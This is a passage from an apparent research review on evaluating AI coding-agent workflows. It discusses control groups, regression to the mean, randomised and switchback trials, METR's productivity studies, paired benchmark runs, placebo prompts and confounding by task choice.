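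*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) followed fourteen experienced engineers on three web projects before and after a workflow change. They used AI tools as usual for two months, then had to use Spec Kit for medium and high-impact changes for the next two months. The typical time to deliver a feature fell from 8–12 working days to 6–9. Rollbacks fell from 2–4 a month to at most one, and the share of changed lines that developers reverted within two weeks fell from 12–18% to 6–10%. Writing the specification and plan took 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature.

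These are large improvements, but no team kept the old workflow for comparison. Farrag acknowledges that better models could explain some of the change, and describes the figures as approximate, but still concludes that specification discipline, "not model capability", limits dependable AI-assisted software. The pilot adds little support for that conclusion, since the specifications and the models may have improved together. A comparison with even one similar team working without Spec Kit over the same four months would have made the evidence much stronger.

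*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* has the controls that Farrag lacks. It follows 401 repositories in which an agent was the first visible AI tool, and matches them to 606 controls with the same programming language and similar past activity. Using the imputation estimator, it finds that adoption raised commits by 36%, warnings from automatic code checks by 18% and a measure of code complexity by 35%. In another 117 repositories, which already used AI coding editors, output hardly changed but complexity rose by 43%.

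The complexity figure for those 117 repositories is doubtful, because their complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before they adopted agents. The paper calls such early differences "concerning" but too scattered to show a clear violation of parallel trends. The 36% rise in commits is probably an overestimate, because the study excludes adopters that soon became inactive but not controls that did. It includes an adopter only if agents opened at least ten pull requests there, which leaves out projects that tried an agent and then stopped work, and it has no similar rule for controls. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) divides the same adopters by whether they keep written configuration for their agents, which comes closer to a comparison of workflows.

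*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. The records come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and they cover finished work as well as code. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits. The number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Commit counts alone would not have shown this gap between code written and tasks completed, which Chen and Stratton trace to code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

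### Reviews that changed in both groups

A control group is especially valuable when a before-and-after comparison confirms what everyone expected. For example, many people worry about automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine's work less carefully once it seems reliable. Developers who work with agents every day might start approving changes they would once have questioned.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) measures 11 aspects of how 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories coded, tested and reviewed before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. On that evidence alone, a company might reasonably have blamed the agents and added a compulsory review step.

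But Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way. Awan concludes that the decline in thoroughness reflects wider changes in software development rather than agent adoption. If that is right, a company that added a review step to counteract complacency would be addressing the wrong cause, although its reviews might still need improving.

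Some differences remained after Awan accounted for the controls. Pull request descriptions in the adopting repositories were 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved slightly, while developers' coding effort stayed about the same. Awan interprets this as developers putting more work into documentation and testing. The testing result supports that view better than the descriptions do, because agents often draft descriptions, and the extra length may come only from how the agent writes.

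The conclusion about reviews depends on the control developers working without agents. Awan's data come from AIDev, a collection that identifies agents through pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own census and found that it missed 79% of the repositories where they had detected Claude Code from commits. If some of Awan's controls were using agents unnoticed, complacency could have affected both groups, and subtracting one group's results from the other's would have hidden part of the effect.

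Larsen and Moghaddam give a rough correction for this problem. If a share c of the controls has adopted agents undetected, the true effect is about the observed effect divided by 1 − c. At their estimate of 8.9% undetected adoption, a 6.7% effect rises only to 7.4%. But if half the controls had adopted agents, a true 20% decline in review comments would show up as 10%, and a study with 228 controls might be too small to distinguish that from chance. Awan's result is therefore good evidence that agents didn't cause the whole decline, but weaker evidence that they caused none of it.

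Other studies of review reached different conclusions. Chen and Stratton found that reviews became slower and attracted more comments after firms adopted agents. This may be because Chen and Stratton studied companies, where the same reviewers have to check a growing amount of code, while Awan studied open-source developers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that people became more careful with agents' work over time. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for pull requests written by humans.

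That paper also describes how such findings can depend on the definition of independent review. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it could count as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than humans' do under the first definition, and less under the second. A control group can't resolve this, because researchers have to choose a definition before they can compare the groups.

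### Teams choose when to change

The main weakness of before-and-after studies is that teams usually choose when to change, often because something has gone wrong. Suppose a team's incidents vary randomly around an average of 10 a month. One month it has 16, so its manager adds an approval step. The next month it has 10, and the team credits the approvals, although the number would probably have fallen without them.

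If the month with 16 incidents was bad luck, the team should expect about 10 the next month, even if the approvals do nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, this team will have a month with 16 or more about once every 20 months. The month after one with 16 incidents will have fewer about 95% of the time, so a team that responds to its worst months will nearly always see an improvement.

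Adding a control group doesn't solve the problem. If other teams average 10 incidents in both months, difference-in-differences gives (10 − 16) − (10 − 10) = −6, and the useless approval step still appears to prevent six incidents. The trends weren't parallel because only the adopter was likely to improve after a bad month.

Matching can help if the control also averages 10 incidents a month and happened to have 16 that month. Both teams should then return to 10, and the estimate is correctly zero. But matching can do harm if the adopter normally has 16 incidents and the analyst matches it to a team that averages 10 but had a bad month. The adopter stays at 16 while the control falls back to 10, so the approvals appear to cause six incidents. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and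 creates it in others.

A longer history protects better against this error. If the team averages its incidents over the 12 months before the approvals, including the bad month, its baseline is 10.5 a month and the spurious improvement shrinks from 6 incidents to 0.5. Monthly estimates would also show the spike just before the change. This is another reason to be cautious about Farrag's results, which rest on a two-month baseline, because two unlucky months could make any new workflow look good.

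Data from before a change is less helpful when the reason for the change has lasting effects of its own. For example, a new technical lead might introduce written specifications and also insist on better tests. If both changes begin in the same month, the earlier data cannot separate their effects.

Researchers therefore look for cases where something other than the state of the project determined when the change happened. Chen and Stratton argue that firms adopted AI tools at different times partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer at some firms than at others. Recent incidents are unlikely to explain why a firm's legal approval is slow, so this argument deals well with regression to the mean. It is less convincing about long-term trends, since firms with slow approvals may be larger or more heavily regulated and may grow differently for those reasons.

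An order from management also takes the choice away from individual teams. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers for 28 months, before and after a company-wide mandate to use AI. Because the mandate applied to everyone, there were no unaffected colleagues to serve as controls. It also came with a target of doubling output, which could have changed how people worked even without AI. A company that wants to introduce a workflow everywhere could avoid both problems by introducing it to a few teams at a time, in random order.

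## The case for randomising real work

A company that introduces a workflow to its teams in random order is running an experiment. The teams' deadlines, skills and recent incidents can't have influenced which of them start first. The argument for randomising is that no other method offers this protection. Randomising balances even the characteristics that nobody recorded, whereas adjustment balances only those an analyst has measured, and comparing a project with its own past balances only those that stay the same.

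Random assignment makes groups comparable only on average, so the groups in a single trial can still differ by chance. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) overstates this when it says that random assignment "ensures" that differences in outcomes come from the treatment. When Accenture gave a random group of its developers an AI coding assistant, that group had been making 3.6 commits a week before the trial, against 2.6 in the control group (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, 2025). Statisticians can calculate how large such chance differences tend to be, and a confidence interval allows for them. They have no similar calculation for the bias that arises when developers choose a workflow for unrecorded reasons.

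### Tasks, operators or teams

The smallest unit to randomise is usually the task. A developer lists some tasks, and a coin flip decides which workflow to use for each. Every developer uses both workflows, so differences in skill largely cancel out, and a few people can supply many comparisons. But if one workflow leaves specifications in the project, they can also help with later tasks done without that workflow, in which case the trial underestimates the workflow's effect.

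Randomising by operator stops people from carrying habits between workflows, because each person uses only one. The cost is precision, since operators differ so much. Cui and colleagues studied trials at three companies with 4,867 developers in total. They estimated that using GitHub Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 26%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. (These trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot suggested code as people typed and was not an agent.)

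Randomising by team also keeps colleagues who share code from affecting each other's results. But teammates tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With m people per team and a correlation of ρ between teammates' outcomes, a trial needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as one that randomises individuals. Microsoft assigned 1,130 of its developers in teams that averaged 6.2 people. If ρ was 0.1, they provided about as much information as 740 developers assigned individually.

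A staggered rollout, in which every team eventually gets the workflow, is easier for managers to accept. The unnamed third company in Cui and colleagues' study gave 3,054 developers access to Copilot this way. But the last teams got access only six weeks after the first, which left little time for a comparison. The standard error of the estimated effect was 43 percentage points, compared with 13 at Microsoft.

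### Switching back and forth

A company with only one team can run a switchback experiment, in which the whole team uses the structured workflow in some randomly chosen weeks and the unstructured one in the others. Colleagues can't spoil the comparison by influencing each other, because they all use the same workflow at once.

Earlier weeks can still affect later ones, which statisticians call carryover. Suppose 60% of tasks succeed without structure and 70% with it. Specifications written in a structured week stay in the project and raise success to 66% the next week if it is unstructured. If half of the unstructured weeks follow a structured one, their average success rate is 63%, and the measured effect is 7 points instead of 10.

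The usual remedy is to ignore the first part of each block, called a burn-in period. Hu and Wager (2022) show in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* that without burn-in, the error of a standard design shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error requires an experiment eight times as long. With well-chosen burn-in periods, the rate is close to T^(−1/2), and the experiment needs to be only a little more than four times as long.

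Those results assume that the influence of the past fades quickly. If a specification stays useful for months, every week after the first structured one is affected and no burn-in period is long enough. The team could delete its specifications at the end of each block, but it would be testing a workflow that nobody uses. Work with agents can also involve large carryover, costly switching and rapid changes to the system, and *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises that switchbacks may be unsuitable under any of these conditions.

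Switchbacks also contain less information than they seem to. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that they can produce many observations from few independent assignments. Suppose a team logs 500 sessions over four weeks and uses the structured workflow in two of those weeks. There are only six ways to choose the two weeks, so even if the workflow has no effect, the structured weeks will be the best two one time in six, however many sessions each week contains. With three structured weeks out of six, the chance falls to one in 20. A company with several projects can do better by balancing their schedules so that both workflows are in use every week.

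### Encouraging instead of requiring

Some companies can't require a workflow, or don't want to. They can still choose at random who sees a prompt recommending it. Suppose the prompt raises use of the workflow from 30% of tasks to 60%, and the success rate rises from 70% to 73%. The Wald estimator divides the change in success by the change in use:

(73 − 70) / (0.60 − 0.30) = 3 / 0.30 = 10 percentage points.

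The prompt changed the workflow for 30% of tasks. If it had no effect on the others, those 30% must have gained an average of 10 points to raise the overall rate by 3. Economists call this 10-point gain a local average treatment effect because it applies only to the tasks whose workflow the prompt changed. It leaves out the 30% where the operator would have used the workflow anyway and the 40% where the operator ignored the prompt. The calculation also assumes that the prompt didn't cause any operator to avoid the workflow.

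The most doubtful assumption is that the prompt affects success only through the workflow. A message recommending specifications might make people think harder about a task even when they don't write one. If that alone adds 1 point to everyone's success rate, the workflow's effect is (3 − 1) / 0.30, or 6.7 points. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, raises the same concern, since access to an AI assistant could affect workers even when they don't use its suggestions. Dividing by 0.30 also magnifies chance variation, so a 3-point margin of error in the success rates becomes 10 points in the estimated effect.

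Cui and colleagues needed a version of this estimator because many developers with access to Copilot never tried it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two more emails months later.

They also applied difference-in-differences to the same data, which offers a rare check on that method. At Accenture, it gave a 53% increase in pull requests, while the estimate based on random assignment was 18%. At Microsoft, it gave 8%, compared with 27% from random assignment. These figures suggest that even the direction of any bias is hard to predict, so readers can't correct for it by simply discounting observational estimates. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experimental estimates have standard errors of 19 and 13 points and the two methods cover somewhat different developers.

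Companies also find it hard to keep such trials going. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too, and a second trial at Accenture failed after layoffs affected 42% of the participants.

### METR's first trial

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two randomised trials of AI assistance on real programming tasks. The trials compare working with AI to working without it, rather than one workflow to another, but they are a good test of whether randomising real work is practical.

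Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks of up to about two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including changes after code review.

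The researchers defined the tasks before randomisation, which gave the trial a fair outcome measure. If they had counted pull requests instead, AI could have seemed to raise productivity merely by leading developers to split their work into smaller pieces.

Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to take 24% less time. Even afterwards, they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, so anyone relying on their impressions would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

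The 19% comes from a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + error.

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. A β of 0.174 corresponds to 19% more time, because e^0.174 is about 1.19. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the AI group's tasks had somewhat longer forecasts. Adjusting for the forecasts corrects this without adding bias, because the developers made them before the coin flip.

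Developers mostly followed their assignments, but they used AI in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden and didn't use it in 16% of those where it was allowed. The result is therefore the intention-to-treat effect of allowing AI. These lapses make the two groups more alike, so they are unlikely to have caused the slowdown. A few developers left tasks unfinished, but those who didn't had a similar slowdown of 21%. Becker and colleagues couldn't rule out an effect of task order, because developers chose the order after learning their assignments and may have saved their best hours for tasks without AI.

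After the trial, one developer said they probably wouldn't take part again because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.

### METR's second trial

That objection became the main problem in METR's next trial, which began in August 2025 with the same basic design. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, supplying more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI helped.

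The developers who expected most from AI were often unwilling to join, so the trial lacks the people who may have gained most. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

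When developers withhold tasks from a randomised trial, the trial measures AI's effect only on the tasks they submit. The comparison among those tasks is still fair, because a coin flip divides them. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 40% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 22.5%. If the developer withholds every task in the second half, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

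Dropping tasks after random assignment is worse, because it makes the groups unequal. Suppose each group has five one-hour tasks and five five-hour tasks, and AI makes no difference to how long they take. Both groups average three hours per task. If developers abandon four of the long tasks in the group without AI, its average falls to 1 hour and 40 minutes, and AI appears to make tasks take 80% longer. Some developers in METR's trial were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of them, though METR judges this a smaller problem than refusal and withholding.

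METR describes three other problems as less severe, and their direction is harder to predict. Developers said they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, which the trial could miss because they listed tasks before the coin flip. That probably hides some of the benefit. The quality of the work also differed. Time alone understates the benefit if developers used AI to write extra tests and documentation, and overstates it if they accepted worse code. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran and didn't know how much time to report. Counting all the waiting time would make AI look slower than it was.

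METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. This is plausible, but it relies on developers knowing which tasks AI would help with, and the developers in the first trial had been badly wrong about AI's average effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the second trial's data and suggests that developers have some idea. It estimates a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, compared with 6% overall. TFD then assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that their speedups would be similar to the highest estimates in the data, which gives an overall speedup of about 20%. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, and doesn't calculate the uncertainty. The 20% figure shows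 how much selection could matter and is not an estimate of the true effect.

METR lists six ways to continue. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that developers give up less by following the rules. It could randomise by developer, which would leave them little reason to withhold particular tasks. But this would reduce precision and make people even less willing to risk being assigned to the group without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would prevent withholding but lose the realism that made the first trial unusual. METR also plans to keep testing what agents can do alone, and to study transcripts and other observational data, which brings back confounding.

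The remaining option is to ask people. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found a slowdown, although it measured time rather than value and studied different people. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been.

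### When both groups use AI

A trial comparing two agent workflows would avoid the biggest problem METR had, because nobody would have to give up AI. Developers would also have less reason to choose different kinds of tasks, since they would have agents either way.

Developers would still refuse or withhold some tasks, but the resulting bias might run in the opposite direction. A developer may keep a five-minute fix out of the trial to avoid having to write a specification for it. If structure helps small fixes least, the trial will then overestimate its average benefit. Developers who favour specifications might instead hold back their riskiest changes, which would make structure look less useful than it is. Researchers could check for both patterns by asking developers to register every task, including those they want to exclude, and to say which workflow they would have chosen.

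They could also assign the disliked workflow less often. If developers knew that only one task in five would require a specification, more of them might submit all their work. The drawback is moderate, as an 80:20 split needs about 56% more tasks than an even split for the same precision.

Differences in quality would probably matter more than they did for METR, because a structured workflow often requires tests and documents. Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as finished, and ideally have someone judge the code without knowing which workflow produced it. Timing would still be difficult if one workflow lets the agent run alone for longer. Compliance would also be harder to check. A screen recording shows whether someone opened an AI tool, but not whether a developer in the unstructured group planned the whole feature mentally before typing it as one long prompt.

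Some parts of a workflow are easy to randomise because users hardly notice them. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain) describes a test at Cursor in which both groups used the same model, but only one group's agent could search code by meaning as well as by exact text. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when it had the extra tool, and 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. A company can't hide an approval step this way, because the operator has to give the approval.

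Effects may also be small when both groups have a capable agent. If 70% of tasks succeed under one workflow, a trial needs about 290 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate to 80%. Detecting a rise to 75% takes about 1,250 tasks in each group, which is five times as many as METR's first trial had in total. Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures takes far more.

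## The case for running fixed tasks under each workflow

Researchers can run an agent on the same task under each workflow by restoring the project's files and opening a new session, so that the agent has no memory of its earlier attempt. A developer who has already built an export button can't build it again as if for the first time. Because each task serves as its own control, neither workflow gets the easier tasks. Developers also can't withhold the work they care about, and nobody has to give up a tool they like.

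The runs are also cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, while METR paid its developers at least $50 an hour.

### Two copies of the same project

In a paired experiment, researchers run every task under both workflows with the same model, budget and grader, usually a set of automatic tests. For each task, they subtract one workflow's result from the other's, then average the differences.

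In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this design to test 98 skills, which are instruction documents that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They derived ten tasks from each skill's content, which should have favoured the skills. For each task, they started two identical copies of a real project and gave the agent the skill in only one. Across 3,920 pairs, the average share of tests passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it.

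Of the 98 skills, four helped significantly and two did significant harm. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results, so some of these six are probably flukes. The largest gain, 17.7 points, is more convincing because it has a clear cause. The skill leads the agent to use a software library that the tasks call for, and half of the runs without the skill never added that library.

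Keeping everything but the workflow equal takes some care. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice, so it is safer to alternate between workflows than to finish all the runs of one first. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that a limit on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) cut the success rate on small program-repair tasks from 73.5% to 53.5%. A workflow with a larger token allowance could do better for that reason alone. But an equal, tight limit would disadvantage a structured workflow, which uses part of its allowance on documents.

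Noisy grading can make even a fair comparison unreliable. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 AI-written analyses of a single cancer research task, 12 of them produced with skills. Two experts rated the analyses produced with skills 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average.

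### Why pairing shrinks the error

Let A and B be the scores on one task under two workflows. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the squared standard error of the average difference over n tasks as

SE² = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

Pairing usually reduces the error, because tasks that are hard under one workflow tend to be hard under the other. This makes the covariance term positive, whereas it would be zero without pairing.

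Suppose 70% of tasks succeed under one workflow and 75% under the other, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores. The variances are 0.21 and 0.19 and the covariance is 0.10, so pairing halves the variance of the difference between scores from 0.40 to 0.20. Detecting this difference then takes about 625 tasks, each run under both workflows, instead of 2,500 tasks split between two separate groups.

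An agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so researchers should run each task several times. With K runs per workflow, Miller's approach gives

SE² = [V + (R(A) + R(B)) / K] / n.

V is how much the true effect varies from task to task, and R(A) and R(B) are the run-to-run variances. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that run-to-run noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so extra runs are often worthwhile.

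But extra runs do not reduce V. Suppose a workflow's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, and researchers run ten tasks 100 times under each workflow. The standard error of the average effect is at least 20/√10, or 6.3 points. An analyst who treats the 1,000 runs per workflow as 1,000 separate tasks will get a standard error of about 2 points and may report an effect that would disappear with ten other tasks. Researchers should therefore average each task's runs first, then compute the uncertainty across tasks.

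### Context files

Many projects contain an AGENTS.md file, which describes the code to agents and gives instructions for working with it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files with four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small open model. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection from popular Python projects that had no such files. They also built CTXBENCH, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied such a file. The agents worked with no file, a file written by a language model or, on CTXBENCH, the developers' file.

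| Compared with no file | Success rate | p-value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written file, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written file, CTXBENCH | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file, CTXBENCH | +2.4 points | 0.21 | up to +19% |

The agents did follow the files. For example, they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. The model-written files may have added little because they repeated the projects' documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, these files raised success by 2.7 points on average.

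The study found a gain of 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +6 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful gain. Each agent also ran each task only once.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated each task three times but used far fewer tasks, 17 for Codex and 15 for Claude Code, from three projects. The agents worked with no file, with the whole AGENTS.md file in the prompt, or with a wiki to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no file and 56% with either the file or the wiki. Codex passed 59% with no file, 57% with the file and 53% with the wiki. None of these differences was significant.

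Khatri's experiment could easily have missed a real difference, though. By Khatri's own calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Most tasks passed every time or failed every time, whatever the agent had read, so they couldn't favour either condition. In the same simulation, increasing the runs per task from three to ten raises the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, although Khatri concludes that more runs "barely" help.

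Khatri also read the near misses, where an agent failed only a few tests. The agents had made design or coding mistakes that no fact from a context file would have prevented. In one project, though, the file may have saved time. It included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run on average instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks and could be due to chance.

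### Complete and incomplete plans

SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold, normally gives the model a four-step plan: explore the code, reproduce the bug, fix it, and check the fix. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of this instruction with four models, mainly on 497 real bug reports and feature requests, and analysed 21,120 runs. Every model solved fewer issues without the plan than with it. Repeating the plan every five steps improved results further. Liu and colleagues also conclude that a plan missing the reproduction or checking step gives worse results than no plan.

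Part of that last result came from formatting errors. When the plan left out the reproduction step, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its commands in the wrong format on 349 issues, which led to repeated errors and ended many runs early. Its sharp drop in performance is therefore weak evidence about planning. The plan was also only incomplete, whereas operators most need to catch plans that misunderstand the request.

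Single runs can mislead, and in this study they exaggerated how often planning does harm. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini solved 34 issues that it had failed to solve with one. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, only 4 of those 34 went unsolved in all three runs.

Researchers can assign a plan but not how closely the agent follows it. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely on the issues it failed to solve, though the difference was not significant. This is probably because it skipped steps on easy issues. Comparing runs that followed the plan closely with runs that didn't therefore brings back confounding by difficulty, even in a controlled experiment.

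### Placebo documents

Adding a document to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, and the extra text can affect an agent regardless of what the document contains. Medical trials use a placebo to handle a similar problem, and Nabi and colleagues used one in their budget experiment, which ran 136 tasks four times in each condition. All three conditions below had the same enforced token limit.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Success rate |
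|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| A statement of the token limit | 57.9% |
| An unrelated sentence of similar length | 60.7% |

Telling the agent about its budget limit seems to raise success by 4.4 points compared with adding no sentence, but it lowers success by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7) compared with adding an unrelated placebo sentence. Without the placebo, a researcher would have credited the budget information with a benefit that any sentence might have produced. The placebo may not have been perfectly neutral, though, because it described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations. The tasks were also small, and a single sentence may matter less in a long session.

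Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, applied the idea to whole documents. They gave agents a relevant web-development skill, an irrelevant skill of nearly the same length, or no skill. With the Qwen model, the relevant skill lowered the success rate by 2.3 points and the irrelevant one lowered it by 3.5. The relevant content therefore added an estimated 1.2 points and the loss came from the skill's length, which suggests shortening it. With GPT-5.1, the relevant skill lowered the success rate by 1.3 points and the irrelevant one by only 0.2. The content itself seems to have misled that model, which suggests rewriting the skill.

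In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) used instructions for organising office supplies as the placebo. Models passed 67.5% of data-science tasks with a relevant skill, 66.9% with the office-supply skill and 68.3% with neither. The tests used single prompts rather than agent sessions.

A placebo skill is useful only if the agent reads it. *Cortex* (2026) describes adding placebo skills to the candidates for an agent's skill library, but the agent never opened them in the tests that decided which skills to keep.

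### What the runs leave out

In most fixed-task experiments, someone else has chosen and described the task, the agent works alone, and the run ends when the tests finish. These experiments estimate a scaffold's effect on those tasks, which can differ greatly from a workflow's effect in use. The difference may be small for a context file, but it is much larger for an approval step, whose benefit depends on what the operator notices.

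Detailed task descriptions can also hide the value of a specification. For CTXBENCH, Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent turn each task into a detailed description of the expected behaviour. When they rewrote SWE-bench tasks in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57% to 71% and the Qwen model's from 30% to 47%. These gains are far larger than any from a context file, although the agent writing the descriptions had seen the solutions. A workflow designed to produce such a description adds little when every task already comes with one.

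Fixed-task experiments also leave out maintenance. Researchers discard the project after each run, so the results don't include any help a specification would give with later changes or any delay badly structured code would cause.

### Adding an operator

Researchers can add operators to fixed-task studies. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) did so in *WAYPOINT* to test a tool for reviewing an agent's plan before the agent writes code. They cite the plan study by Liu and colleagues, which they say covered 16,991 runs, as evidence that plan quality matters. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the agent's built-in planning mode. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

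Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. Carrying out the plan cost an average of $4.15 with Waypoint and $3.29 without it. Yet all 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, as did 16 more that agents wrote with no plan. One implementation passed even though it left out the planned web and mobile changes. Felder and colleagues learned more by checking whether the agents did what developers had asked for during review. The agents carried out 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the others, though the two sets of requests differed.

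Adding people also weakens the pairing, because a developer who has already planned a feature can't plan it again from scratch. Each participant therefore used the two tools on different features. The participants didn't know the code, hadn't chosen the features and never had to maintain the result.

Larger studies of this kind would be expensive. The 625 paired tasks in the earlier example require 1,250 sessions. If each takes a developer 35 minutes at $50 an hour, the total is about $36,000, compared with roughly $2,300 for the same number of runs by agents alone. Differences between developers would add noise and increase the number of sessions needed.

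A cheaper option is to have a second language model play the operator. The researchers could tell it in advance that cancelled invoices don't belong in the export, and it could then answer the agent's questions and approve or reject the documents the agent writes. The runs would stay repeatable, but the researchers would have to decide how carefully the simulated operator reads. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming or rushing through plans, and one said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter". A simulated operator that reads every line would make approval steps look more effective than they are.

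## Do task size and project maturity explain the differences?

Running the same tasks under both workflows removes any difference between the tasks. In logged sessions the tasks can differ, because developers decide which work deserves extra structure. Medical researchers face a similar problem when doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, who may die more often than others even if the drug helps. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* calls this confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for prescribing a drug is associated with the outcome.

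### Which tasks get a specification

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed Reddit discussions, and found that most people use spec-driven development selectively. Developers who use spec-driven tools mostly decide by task size, writing specifications for large features and prompting the agent directly for bug fixes, prototypes and one-off scripts. Others decide by risk, and one said that the consequences of failure determine how rigorous a specification has to be. Those who decided by risk also preferred specifications when they already had a clear idea of what they wanted. Some practitioners with only a vague idea built a prototype first.

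These reasons bias a comparison in opposite directions. Large and risky tasks fail more often, which makes structure look worse than it is, while tasks that someone has already thought through succeed more often, which makes it look better. The second effect may be large, since detailed task descriptions raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 14 points in the context-file experiments.

Opposite biases can cancel out, and then adjusting for only one of them makes the estimate worse. Suppose a workflow has no effect. Small, clear tasks succeed 90% of the time. The success rate is 20 percentage points lower if a task is large and another 20 points lower if it is vague. Developers use the workflow mainly for large, clear tasks, so 80% of the tasks done with it are large and 80% are clear. Of the tasks done without it, 20% are large and 20% are clear. Size and clarity are unrelated within each group.

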